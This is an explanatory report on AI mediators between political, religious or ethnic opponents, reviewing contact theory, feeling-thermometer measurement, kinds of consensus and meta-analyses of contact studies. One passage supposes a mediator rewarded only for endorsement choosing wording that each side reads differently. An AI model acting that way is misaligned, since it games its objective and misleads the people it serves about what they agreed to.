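# Can AI-Mediated Dialogue Between Divided Groups Produce Real Agreement?

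## Contact between groups, and where AI enters

Intergroup contact is interaction between members of different social groups, such as soldiers of different ethnic backgrounds sharing a barracks room or a Democrat and a Republican talking on a video call. Social scientists have studied it since the 1930s as a way to reduce prejudice. More recently, researchers have begun to place AI systems, called AI mediators in this report, between people on opposite sides of a political, religious or ethnic divide. Some AI mediators help the two sides talk, some take the place of one side, and some write a text that both sides might endorse.

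Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, measured how much 608 Americans who identify with a party would endure to avoid talking to the other side. Participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period of reflecting on their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of the reflection until the two options seemed equally bad, and participants had to go through with their last choice. The break-even point averaged 9.65 minutes of reflection when the conversation partner was a person from the other party and 5.06 minutes when it was a chatbot playing a typical member of that party.

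Chatbots of this kind run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A short written instruction, called a prompt, can make it answer as a typical Republican would or reword a rude message politely.

### Four places for an AI

Suppose two such people do disagree about immigration. The woman, a Democrat, wants legal status for immigrants already in the country, and the man, a Republican, wants more deportations. An AI could act as an intermediary between them in four ways, listed from the most human contact to the least.

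1. It can guide their conversation. The two type to each other, and the AI suggests a calmer wording before she sends a message, or offers a question when the talk stalls. Each still hears from a real opponent.
2. It can stand in for one of them. She talks to a chatbot with a prompt to represent a typical Republican, and he takes no part. Lira Luttges and colleagues call this synthetic contact.
3. It can write for both. Each gives an opinion in private, and the AI drafts a group statement, a text on behalf of people who disagree that aims to win the endorsement of all of them. They can criticize the draft, but they never address each other. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind.
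4. It can select. Many people submit short statements and vote on other people's, and an algorithm ranks highest the ones that win approval from people who usually disagree. This is bridging-based ranking. It does not need a language model, since arithmetic on the votes will do.

The order is rough, because a person who talks to a chatbot does not read the words of real opponents, as she would when voting on their statements, but she can ask the chatbot to explain a view and get a reply.

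### Allport's conditions

The amount of human contact left in AI-mediated dialogue matters because the main theory of how hostile groups come to get along is about people meeting. The psychologist Gordon Allport set out this theory in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). According to *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019), he drew on studies of American housing and workplaces after desegregation. He worried that contact could simply confirm an existing hierarchy, so he expected it to reduce prejudice only under certain conditions. *Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew, 1998) lists four conditions.

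The first is equal status within the situation, even if the groups are unequal outside it. Two private soldiers in the same room have equal status even if one comes from a much richer family, but a homeowner and her cleaner do not, however friendly they are.

Common goals are the second condition. Pettigrew's example is the racially mixed sports team, whose players need each other in order to win.

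Allport also required cooperation, meaning that the groups work together to reach the goal, without competing. The psychologist Elliot Aronson built this into his jigsaw classroom. Each pupil learns one part of a lesson and teaches it to the others, so nobody can master the whole lesson alone.

The last condition is the support of authorities, law or custom. In American public housing in the early 1950s, white tenants of desegregated projects expected their neighbors to approve if they were friendly to black residents, while those in segregated projects feared their neighbors would shun them for it.

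Contact without these conditions can increase prejudice. Pettigrew cites a 1936 study in Alabama, where all four were missing. White students from the North became, on average, more prejudiced against black people with each year they spent there. It is much less clear whether contact needs all four conditions to work. Pettigrew acknowledges that most studies find some benefit even where conditions are missing, and Paluck, Green and Green concluded that researchers had not tested the conditions systematically.

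Some AI mediators fit Allport's scheme badly. Two people in a guided conversation can be equals with a joint task, but a chatbot that imitates a Republican has no social status to compare with the user's, and it is hard to see what goal the two would share. People who comment separately on a draft arguably share the goal of an agreed text, but they are not working on it together in Allport's sense. These methods may still work, but results from barracks and sports teams may not carry over to them.

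### Three kinds of division

The two people in the immigration dispute can be divided in three separate ways. One might be prejudiced and believe that immigrants are lazy. *Intergroup Contact Theory*, a textbook chapter by Müller, Ninković and colleagues, defines prejudice as an unfavorable view of a group and the people in it, which often comes from stereotypes and not from having dealt with them. Each might also dislike people who vote for the other party, which is called affective polarization. They also disagree on policy, since they want different laws.

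The first two are both forms of dislike, but Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, avoid the word "prejudice" for feelings between partisans. They argue that people choose their party but not their race, and that racial prejudice comes with inequalities of power that party rivalry lacks. Affective polarization does not require much disagreement. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* points out that two people can hold almost the same position on taxes or immigration and still distrust each other.

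One of these divisions can shrink while another stays the same. In *Does personal contact with ethnic minorities affect anti-immigrant sentiments?* (2017), Finseraas and Kotsadam randomly assigned some Norwegian conscripts to share a room during eight weeks of basic training with a soldier who had a parent from Africa, Asia, South America or Oceania. They chose the army because it meets all of Allport's conditions: privates have equal rank, share the unit's goals, have to cooperate, and live under an authority that promotes unity. Soldiers with a minority roommate became less inclined to think that immigrants have a poorer work ethic than Norwegians, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Their views on whether immigrants should have the same right to social assistance moved by only 0.04 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The contrast is only suggestive, because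 the margin of error on the welfare question was about 0.17 points either way, so the study could have missed a small shift, and the work-ethic result weakens after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

Santoro and Broockman found a similar gap between feelings and policy views. In video calls of about twelve minutes, Democrats and Republicans who had never met described their perfect day to each other. Only some participants knew that their partner supported the other party. Those participants came away 9 degrees warmer toward the other party's voters on a 100-degree scale, but the researchers found no sign that they had moved toward its policies. In a second study, some pairs instead discussed what they disliked about the other party. These conversations produced no reliable gain in warmth. Participants moved slightly toward the other side's policy views, but the shift was no longer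 statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

A report of warmer feelings therefore doesn't show whether anyone has changed their mind about immigration. Some people would not want warmer feelings to imply a change of mind, since citizens can treat each other decently and still vote for opposite things.

### How researchers measure a change

The 100-degree scale is the feeling thermometer. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asks people to rate a group from 0 to 100, where ratings above 50 are favorable and ratings below 50 are unfavorable. In live interviews, the average rating of the opposite party fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). Ratings of people's own party hardly changed over the same period, from 70.7 to 70.1, according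 to the University of Arizona. The university gives a lower 2024 figure for the opposite party, 20.6. The way people took the survey probably explains much of that gap, because those who fill in the questionnaire alone give ratings 6 to 8 points lower than those who speak to an interviewer.

Good Authority cautions that a low rating is not evidence of hatred, since the question measures only warmth and favorability. It adds that people who rate "the Republican Party" may be thinking of politicians and activists rather than ordinary Republicans. Experiments on contact often have participants rate voters instead, so their scores are not directly comparable with the national trend.

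To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert results to Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In one experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats who had talked to a "Republican" chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 on average, and Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot rated them at 17.0. The standard deviations were 22.3 and 19.8, which combine to about 21. So:

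d = (29.2 − 17.0) / 21 = 0.58

That is a medium effect, but d alone doesn't show that it is a move from very cold to cold, with both averages far below 50. The size of d also depends on the divisor. A before-and-after study by the same researchers found a gain of only 4.3 points but reported a d of 0.37, slightly more than the 0.34 that Santoro and Broockman reported for their 9 degrees. The before-and-after figure evidently divides by the spread in how far individuals moved, which is much narrower than the spread in their ratings.

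In one of the early housing studies that Pettigrew describes, a third of the white tenants who only exchanged greetings with black neighbors developed favorable racial attitudes, compared with three quarters of those who had many dealings with them. Contact may have changed those tenants, or friendlier tenants may have sought more contact. Random assignment removes this doubt because chance decides who gets the contact, so the groups are alike on average beforehand. It can change the result, as the Norwegian army data show. Soldiers who had more friends of foreign background in high school held more favorable views on all three of Finseraas and Kotsadam's questions about immigrants, but contact with randomly assigned roommates clearly changed only the answer about work ethic.

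A delayed measure repeats the question days, weeks or months later. Lira Luttges and colleagues used one to test a five-minute chat between Democrats and a "Republican" bot. Right after the chat, these Democrats were 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than the comparison group (d = 0.46). A week later the difference was about 1 point (d = 0.05), too small to distinguish from zero. A delay also helps because people who have just finished a session on getting along may guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Paluck, Green and Green required a delay of at least one day for evidence that could guide policy. Of the hundreds of contact studies they reviewed, only 27 met that standard and also assigned contact at random.

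Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Salma Mousa in northern Iraq, after the war against ISIS, in which she added Muslim players to randomly chosen Christian soccer teams. Christians with Muslim teammates became over 15 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from an opposing team for a sportsmanship award, and many were still training with their Muslim teammates six months later. But they were no more willing to visit a restaurant in a nearby Muslim-majority city. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025), a review of the wider literature, also concludes that contact changes behavior and attitudes toward the people met more than toward their group as a whole. This is a problem for synthetic contact, because participants don't meet a real person and any benefit has to extend directly to the whole group. The one-week result for the "Republican" chatbot also comes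 only from Democrats, and Republicans might respond differently to a "Democratic" one.

For each kind of AI mediator, then, the question is this: which changes occur, in whom, and do they last?

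## What would count as real agreement

Suppose the Democrat and the Republican who disagree about immigration both sign this sentence: "Immigrants who have lived here for years and stayed out of trouble deserve fair treatment." They may now want the same law. Or she may take "fair treatment" to mean legal status, while he takes it to mean a court hearing before deportation. Or he may have signed because it was late and he wanted to go home. Counting signatures can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a feeling thermometer, which measures only how warmly people feel toward the other side.

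People use "consensus" to mean at least seven different things. Most of these leave the parties disagreeing about something, but several are still worth calling real agreement.

### Shared beliefs, signed texts and compromises

Two people share a belief when they both think the same proposition is true, but a political opinion contains several propositions. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), Dryzek and Niemeyer sort the contents of an opinion into values, beliefs about what a policy will do, and preferences between policies. For example, they found three camps in the debate over the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in the far north of Australia. Pragmatists cared most about the isolated community the road serves and wanted to keep the road open. Preservationists cared most about the forest, thought the road harmed it, and wanted the road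 closed. Optimists also cared most about the forest, but they wanted to keep the road open because they thought tourists who used it would spread concern for the forest.

Optimists therefore share a value with Preservationists but want the opposite thing, and they want the same thing as Pragmatists despite ranking their values differently. A shared belief is real agreement on whatever it covers, but it may not cover the matter in dispute. The two people in the immigration dispute could both believe that the courts are too slow and still vote for opposite laws.

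People endorse a text for many reasons. It may match what they think, or it may just be less bad than they feared. Endorsement by itself is therefore only evidence that some kind of agreement exists, and doesn't show which kind. It is still a tempting measure of success for an AI that writes group statements, because it is easy to count. Endorsement can accompany real agreement even if the signers disagree about much else, as long as they understand what they are signing.

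A compromise might count as real agreement. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes compromise from consensus using the example of a household planning dinner. One member prefers chicken, another beef and another lamb, so they have a consensus that they want meat. They compromise if they eat chicken tonight, because there is only chicken in the refrigerator, and have beef and lamb another day. Following the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, Bhattacharyya and colleagues hold that a successful compromise leaves both parties better off than they would be without one.

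People who accept a compromise prefer it to the alternative they expect, but it may not be their first choice. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe environmentalists who accept "responsible development" in mediation because they expect irresponsible development otherwise. This is real agreement about what to do, but it would be misleading to report it as a change of mind.

### Common ground

The Habermas Machine drafts group statements that aim at common ground rather than shared belief. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe this goal in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, using a term from the study of language. According to Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, a proposition is common ground in a group when all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. Accepting a proposition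 means treating it as true for some reason, which need not be belief.

In an example Stalnaker discusses, Alice tells Bob at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains mineral water, but he lets it pass because he can tell whom she means and a correction would only interrupt her. It is now common ground between them that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it.

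Opponents can also deliberately accept something only for the purposes of a conversation. The woman in the immigration dispute could accept for an evening that deportations will continue, and discuss with the man how to carry them out decently. Their agreement would be real within that conversation, but it wouldn't commit either of them to anything afterward. The wording of the resulting statement can hide this. Tessler and colleagues include sentences that begin "We believe" among the forms that common ground can take, and a reader outside the group would naturally take such a sentence as a report of what its members believe.

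### Agreement for different reasons

The philosopher John Rawls wanted something more durable. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he asked how a democracy can stay stable when its citizens hold incompatible views about the meaning and purpose of life. He thought this diversity was permanent, because only oppressive state power could hold everyone to a single doctrine. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing religious and moral doctrines affirm the same principles of justice for their political institutions, and each has moral grounds for doing so. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide, gives the example of Catholics who accept such principles because of the natural law tradition, and secular humanists who accept similar ones for their own reasons.

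Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that rests only on each side's interests, which he considered fragile. The difference should show when power shifts. A religious minority that supports toleration only because it is weak may drop it after becoming the majority, while one that supports toleration on principle should keep it. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, a later reply to Rawls, argues that an arrangement based on self-interest can survive a change in power. It draws on formal models of democracies in which citizens follow the rules out of self-interest. So people's motives alone don't show whether an agreement will last, and someone has to check later whether it has.

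An overlapping consensus would count as real agreement by almost any standard, even though the parties disagree about nearly all the reasons for it. But they may agree less than they appear to. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron about religious toleration. A Christian might support it because each person answers to God for their own faith, and a follower of John Stuart Mill because ideas should compete freely. Waldron believes the two would end up with different kinds of toleration and so favor different actions in the disputes where people need the principle. For instance, the follower of Mill might see a cartoon that mocks a prophet as part of the free competition of ideas, while the Christian might not. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that everyone in Waldron's example is some sort of liberal, so they start out much closer together than many divided groups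 do.

Rawls looked for principles that people could share for different underlying reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noticed that people often agree without shared principles. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, and leave fundamental questions unresolved. If an abstraction divides them, they move to something more specific. The Optimists and Pragmatists who want to keep the Bloomfield Track open have this kind of agreement, and it is real even though they would justify it differently.

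Conversely, people who would decide particular cases differently can agree on abstract formulas such as "freedom of speech". Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, describes such agreements and considers them crucial to making constitutions. This complicates any complaint about vague wording, because people who write "equality under the law" into a constitution can know that others will argue over it for generations, and they have at least agreed on the terms of the argument. Vague wording becomes a problem when the signers don't know it is vague.

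### Agreeing on what is legitimate

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose a less demanding kind of agreement called meta-consensus, in which opponents agree on which positions are legitimate. On values, each side accepts that the other's values deserve a place in the decision. On matters of fact, each accepts that the other's belief is reasonable to hold. On preferences, the two sides agree on which options are acceptable and what the choice between them is about.

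The last of these has a precise form, which Dryzek and Niemeyer take from the political theorist Christian List. Five options for the Bloomfield Track lie on a line from most access to least: seal the road, cover it with gravel, stabilize the steep slopes, leave it alone, or close it. Someone who thinks access is the issue will have a favorite and like the other options less the further they are from it on either side. Someone who ranks sealing first and closure second must be judging by something other than access. When everyone's ranking has a single peak on the same line, majority votes between pairs of options can't form a cycle in which gravel beats closure, closure beats sealing and sealing beats gravel. The group can then vote to settle disagreements that remain after discussion. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) argue that good deliberation should produce meta-consensus,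 among other outcomes, and that researchers can measure it.

Meta-consensus doesn't require the two sides to like each other. Dryzek and Niemeyer recount a dialogue in Colorado that was supposed to advise the state government on HIV policy. Between 60 and 70 people met with a mediator, first monthly and then weekly. They included gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to go on until the group treated AIDS as a public health issue, while the Christians thought it was entirely a moral one. Everyone wanted fewer deaths, but that was not enough to end the impasse. They made progress only after a long confrontation, when each side realized the other was not going to change its values.

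In their written agreement, the activists and the Christians accepted that prevention had to suit a "range of moral perspectives". The agreement included moral education in schools, which the activists still objected to, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians still objected to. The Christians also still believed that the state should not protect gay people's rights. The two groups reached a real agreement about HIV policy, though they may have been no warmer toward each other than before. The video calls that Santoro and Broockman arranged produced warmth but no movement on policy, so neither warmth nor agreement is a reliable sign of the other.

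Tessler and colleagues also use "meta-consensus" to mean that people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, whatever they think of the outcome itself. Voters do this when they accept an election their party lost. This is real agreement about procedure, and testing for it requires asking the people who lost.

### Same words, different readings

Stalnaker points out that people in a conversation can take different things for granted without anyone noticing. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the workplace in *Illusion of Alignment*. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to "go learn Torch before debugging it", and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old codebase in the programming language Lua, but nothing in their conversation hints at the misunderstanding, and the engineer spends the week on PyTorch, a more modern tool.

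Liu and colleagues define a hidden disagreement by the commitments people take away from a conversation. Take an issue x that the conversation seemed to settle, and let c_A(x) be the commitment that person A would then make on it. A and B have a hidden disagreement on x if

c_A(x) ≠ c_B(x)

even though they appeared to agree. In the example, x is which software to study.

People who mistakenly believe they agree won't report a disagreement when asked, so an AI reads the transcript and writes a few multiple-choice questions about what they meant. Each participant answers alone. If two people pick different options, their answers reveal the disagreement, and nobody has to judge whether their words conflict.

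The researchers tried this on 18 real work meetings, averaging 35 minutes, with 43 participants who were already working together on the task they discussed. Afterwards, participants looked at each question that had split them and marked whether it exposed a genuine disagreement that the meeting had left unresolved. A model that Liu and colleagues had trained for the purpose found an average of 2.89 such disagreements per meeting, counting every case that at least one participant considered genuine. The average falls to 1.89 if only cases that a majority considered genuine are counted, and to 1.22 if everyone had to consider them genuine. Some participants may have formed an opinion only when the AI asked, but for a team about to act on its agreement, that is about as worrying as a disagreement that already existed.

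To compare models, the researchers also generated 300 test dialogues with known disagreements planted in them, and had an AI play the participants. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is, roughly, the share of a model's questions that expose a planted disagreement. Recall is the share of the planted disagreements that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

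F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one dialogue, a product manager and a data scientist agree to check a repair to their software against "the last two weeks". She means everything the system processed in the last two calendar weeks, and he means the latest complete two weeks of transactions, without late filings. The dialogue contains four planted disagreements of this kind. The specially trained model generated five questions. Four of them each exposed a different disagreement, and the other was a repeat. Its precision was therefore 4/5, its recall 4/4, and its F1 score 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8 = 0.89.

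Most results were much worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best of the nine off-the-shelf models compared, with an average F1 of 49.5%. It missed about four in ten of the planted disagreements, and more than half of its scored questions were wasted. Newer models may do better. But GPT-5.4's main problem was a lack of information. Its F1 rose to 84.4% when the researchers gave it the participants' private goals, assumptions and thoughts. An AI mediator that hears from each side in private may have some of this information, and could use it to ask about the points where their readings differ. But if its developers reward it only for winning endorsement, it could just as well settle on wording that both sides accept because they read it differently. Tessler and colleagues also worry that a system built to maximize endorsement in a very large group might produce short, bland statements with little substance.

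Clearer definitions would solve only part of the problem. In Liu and colleagues' test dialogues, 24.2% of the disagreements were about the meaning of a term. Most of the others were about matters such as the standard for success, the scope of a commitment or the procedure to follow. It is also hard to guess how the figures from real meetings would apply to hostile groups. Opponents share fewer assumptions than colleagues do, which should produce more hidden disagreements, but they may also read each other's words more suspiciously and catch more of those disagreements.

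### Five people and the voting age

Tessler and colleagues mention "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" as a question that a group might put to the Habermas Machine. Imagine five people who each send an AI mediator their opinion on this and then all endorse the text that comes back:

> We believe that young people should have a real say in the decisions that affect them, and that the right to vote should come with proper preparation.

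A researcher then asks each of them separately about three concrete applications.

| | Votes at 16 in the next national election? | Votes at 16 in the next local election? | If 16-year-olds get the vote, must they take a citizenship course first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bill | No | No | Yes |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Dev | No | No | Yes |
| Ewan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The group splits three to two on every question. Ana thinks preparing voters is the schools' job, and that a lack of preparation is no reason to turn anyone away from the polls. Bill takes "a real say" to mean a youth council that politicians have to consult. Carol thinks the decisions that affect teenagers are local ones about buses and schools. Dev and Ewan both want the course to be a condition of voting, but Ewan believes most schools already teach it and Dev believes hardly any do.

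Everyone was sincere, and the text supports all of these readings. Bill and Dev give identical answers, but they have an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning they agree on the answer without agreeing on the reasons for it. Their agreement will end as soon as every school offers the course, because Dev will then want votes at 16 and Bill still won't.

The statement has some content, since all five would object to a government that ignored teenagers and taught them nothing about politics. But it doesn't answer the question they started with. A more useful text might be: "We agree that 16-year-olds should have more influence. We disagree about whether this requires a vote, in which elections, and whether a course should come first." Tessler and colleagues also count a statement of this form as common ground, since it can set the agenda for a later discussion.

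### Assent without belief, and assent that fades

The five voters meant what they endorsed, but in other groups people publicly agree to things they privately reject. In what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a view but wrongly assume that most of the others hold it. They go along with it, and each one's silence helps convince the rest.

In the Abilene paradox, a group acts on such a mistake. The name comes from a story by the management scholar Jerry Harvey about a Texas family who drove to Abilene and back on a hot day for a bad meal. Afterwards they discovered that none of them had wanted to go, and that each had agreed because the others seemed keen.

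A group that prizes consensus may be especially prone to this. Dryzek and Niemeyer mention theorists who see pressure to conform in deliberation. They also report the complaint that consensus decision-making, popular in radical groups in the 1970s, hid informal oppression by not allowing dissent. Caucus mediation, in which the parties deal with the mediator separately, should help. Tessler and colleagues argue that people who never interact directly don't feel the wish to look good to each other and may be more open about what they feel. Pluralistic ignorance can also lead members of two hostile groups to hide their willingness to compromise, because each of them thinks their own side would disapprove.

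A person may also agree sincerely in a friendly session, then change their mind after a week among people who think otherwise, or after the balance of power has shifted in their favor. Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans after five minutes with a "Republican" chatbot, but that warmth had almost gone a week later. Although warmth is a feeling rather than an agreement, there is no obvious reason to expect an agreement from a similar session to last longer. Tessler and colleagues say it remains an open question whether people accept a proposal in the long term if they reached it without the trust and empathy that can grow face to face.

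### Six tests

These failures, together with the research on contact, suggest six things to check before calling an agreement real.

1. Same meaning in concrete cases. Researchers can put specific applications to the participants separately, as with the voting age. Vague wording passes only if the signers know that it is vague and have chosen to leave the cases for later.

2. Private endorsement. People should still support the agreement when nobody from either side can see their answer. An anonymous rating is better evidence than a show of hands, though a participant may still want to please the researcher.

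3. Persistence. The same people should hold to the agreement at a delayed measure. The one-day minimum that Paluck, Green and Green set for contact studies is a low bar for an agreement that is supposed to guide a law. Ideally, the delay would include a change that gives one side a reason to back out.

4. Accurate understanding of the other side. Each side should be able to describe the other's view in terms that the other accepts, or predict how its members would answer a set of questions. On the Bloomfield Track, a citizens' jury of twelve people deliberated about the road. None of them was hostile to either the forest or the community, before or after, but many of them began by assuming that a gain for one had to be a loss for the other. Correcting such a mistake can bring people closer. Accurate understanding can also reveal that a disagreement is deeper than anyone thought, and a dialogue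 that does so has passed this test.

5. Extension to the wider group. The people in the room usually belong to much larger groups, whose members took no part. The dialogue in Colorado involved at most 70 people, in a state of millions. An agreement extends if people on both sides who only read it afterwards also endorse it, or if the participants treat other members of the opposing group differently.

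6. Costly behavior. Endorsing a text takes a second. Better evidence would be that people defend it in front of their own side, give money to it, or keep to it when breaking it would pay. The Christian soccer players in Iraq who kept training with Muslim teammates paid for it in time and effort.

The tests are largely independent. The voting-age statement could easily pass the tests of private endorsement and persistence but fail the test of meaning, because five people can keep believing five different readings of it for years.

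### Does any agreement pass all six?

Very few agreements probably pass these tests. A ceasefire can save thousands of lives even if the enemies who sign it loathe it in private and understand each other badly. Old friends who vote for different parties may understand each other perfectly and never agree on a tax rate. If the tests rule out both cases, they seem too strict for any agreement to count as real. Some political theorists would also object that democracy needs open conflict more than it needs agreement.

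Different kinds of agreement have to meet different standards. Tessler and colleagues note that resolving a conflict may depend mainly on trust and empathy, while deliberation in business or politics may mostly involve settling the text of a document. A ceasefire has to mean the same thing to both armies, down to which side of a river they may stand on, and it has to last even when breaking it is tempting. The soldiers' private opinions matter much less. Two neighbors who want to stop avoiding each other may have no written agreement, so the useful checks are whether they understand each other and whether they still talk a month later. A panel that advises a city council on the voting age needs a statement that has one meaning, that its members privately support, and that other residents would accept. The members don't have to sacrifice anything for it.

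If the test for an AI mediator depends on its purpose, the developer could wait for the results and then announce whichever purpose fits them. Naming the purpose in advance prevents this. A company that sells a mediator as a way to write advice for a city council has to show that the people who signed the advice understand it the same way. A rise in feeling thermometer scores would not show this.

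## What face-to-face contact changes, and for how long

People tried to reduce hostility between groups by having their members meet long before there were AI mediators. The best-known evidence that this works is a 2006 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, by the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp. According to *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, it covered 515 studies from the 1940s to 2000, with over 250,000 participants in 38 countries. About half the studies dealt with race or ethnicity, and the rest with prejudice against other groups, such as disabled people, the elderly, and gays and lesbians.

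People with more contact were, on average, less prejudiced. Lowe gives the average effect as a Cohen's d of 0.43. Psychologists often express the same result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is:

r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.43 / √(0.43² + 4) ≈ 0.21

The correlation between contact and prejudice is usually written as −0.21, where the minus sign means that prejudice tends to be lower where contact is higher. Its square is 0.04, so differences in contact account for about 4% of the variation in prejudice.

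Pettigrew and Tropp considered it settled that contact between groups reduces prejudice. They reported that contact improved attitudes toward the other group as a whole, and even toward groups that weren't involved. It also helped when Allport's conditions weren't met, although it seemed to help more when they were.

But most of their data could not show that contact was the cause. Surveys of the general population made up 71% of the studies. In one, Pettigrew asked 3,806 people in four Western European countries about their contact with immigrants, and those who reported more contact viewed immigrants more favorably. He adjusted for seven other differences between respondents, but people who already like immigrants are also more likely to befriend them. Another 24% compared people in some program with people outside it, without random assignment. Only 5% were experiments, and eight of those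 measured anything a day or more after the contact.

### Knowledge, anxiety and empathy

In 2008 Pettigrew and Tropp published a second meta-analysis, which compared three ways contact might reduce prejudice. It might increase knowledge of the other group, lower anxiety about meeting them, or increase empathy. When the Democrat and the Republican discuss immigration, for example, she might learn that many Republicans have immigrant friends. She might arrive expecting a shouting match, find that there isn't one, and be less anxious the next time. Or she might begin to see how the issue looks from his position. All three changes explained some of the effect, but lower anxiety and greater empathy explained more of it than knowledge did.

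This suggests that a fact sheet about the other side would be a poor substitute for meeting them. But the evidence has the same weakness as before, because people who are relaxed about a group may both seek out its members and think well of them.

Experiments give some support to the idea that empathy increases tolerance. Lowe describes a study in Florida by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who sent canvassers door to door to talk about either recycling or transgender people, chosen at random. The conversations about transgender people, which included an exercise in taking another person's perspective, raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the gain lasted at least three months. In later experiments the gain was about half as large, and conversations that offered only arguments had no effect.

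Some of the Florida canvassers were transgender, but this made little difference. Lowe reanalyzed the data and found that meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 standard deviations at the first follow-up and had no reliable effect after that. In one of the later experiments, meeting an immigrant canvasser made attitudes toward immigrants very slightly worse. What the canvassers said mattered much more than who they were, which fits poorly with contact theory. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an AI mediator, since an AI can't be a member of the other group, but all of these canvassers were people who came to the door in person.

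### Smaller effects in stricter studies

In Paluck, Green and Green's review of experiments with random assignment and a delayed measure, prejudice was lower with contact in 24 of 27 comparisons. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, almost the same as Pettigrew and Tropp's.

That average combines very different kinds of prejudice. Contact with disabled people had especially large effects. The average for racial, ethnic, religious and anti-immigrant prejudice together was 0.25. None of the studies of racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25, so we don't know whether a fifty-year-old would respond the same way.

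There was also a sign of publication bias. Small studies give more erratic results than large ones. If researchers publish the impressive results and leave the others in a drawer, the small studies that reach print will exaggerate the effect. Paluck, Green and Green checked for this by relating each study's effect to its standard error, which measures imprecision and shrinks as a study gets larger. The line that fitted best was:

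predicted effect = −0.014 + 2.09 × standard error

A small study with a standard error of 0.2 would be expected to find an effect of about 0.40, a large one with a standard error of 0.05 only about 0.09, and an infinitely large one almost no effect. The margin of error on that last prediction is very wide, from −0.46 to 0.43, so it is a reason for caution rather than a reliable estimate. But the three studies with analysis plans published in advance found an average effect of 0.016, compared with 0.451 for the others.

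Clochard (2022), in *Contact Interventions*, added newer experiments and also found a clear benefit on average, though it was weaker when measured one to thirty days after the contact ended. He found mixed evidence of publication bias. Lowe reports that a 2024 update showed stronger signs of bias and a lower average effect. The update's 13 preregistered studies, whose researchers had publicly recorded their plans beforehand, had an average effect of 0.13.

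Lowe's own review uses only preregistered experiments. He searched two public registries for trials of contact between existing groups, found 46 that qualified, and obtained results for 34 of them, with 35,391 participants in 20 countries. He counted only the outcomes that researchers had named in advance as their main ones, so they could not measure ten things and report only the two that worked. Most of the 12 missing trials had stopped for practical reasons or were still collecting data, so probably few of them are unreported failures.

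| Review | Evidence | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) | 515 studies, 5% of them experiments | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 comparisons with random assignment and a delayed measure | 0.39 |
| Clochard | 37 papers reporting experiments | 0.33 |
| Clochard's 2024 update | 44 papers | 0.22 |
| Lowe | 22 preregistered experiments that isolate the effect of contact | 0.03 to 0.05 |

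Lowe's figure is small, and its margin of error includes zero. If half of people would answer a yes-or-no question favorably, an effect of 0.05 raises that share by about three percentage points. Programs that combined contact with something else, such as job training, did somewhat better, at around 0.1. Results also vary from place to place. Lowe's model predicts that about three quarters of new contact projects will have a positive effect and the remaining quarter will do harm.

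Lowe may be underestimating the effect of contact. Most of these experiments assign individuals to contact, and the comparison group often lives in the same village or studies at the same school. If participants pass their new attitudes on to their neighbors, the comparison group's attitudes improve too, and the measured difference shrinks. Lowe raises this possibility himself, but few researchers have tested it.

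Clochard tested whether Allport's four conditions, along with many other features, predict which projects succeed, and found that none was a strong predictor. Lowe found that the average effect was no larger in the 16 in-person experiments that satisfied every condition. Both compared studies that differ in many other ways, so a better test is to vary one condition within a single experiment. The few researchers who have done this found that some conditions do matter. In Mexico, Greene and colleagues paired supporters of opposing parties for a ten-minute online task and gave some pairs equal status by telling them that both partners' answers would count equally toward a reward. Participants became more tolerant with or without equal status, but the change lasted only among those who had it.

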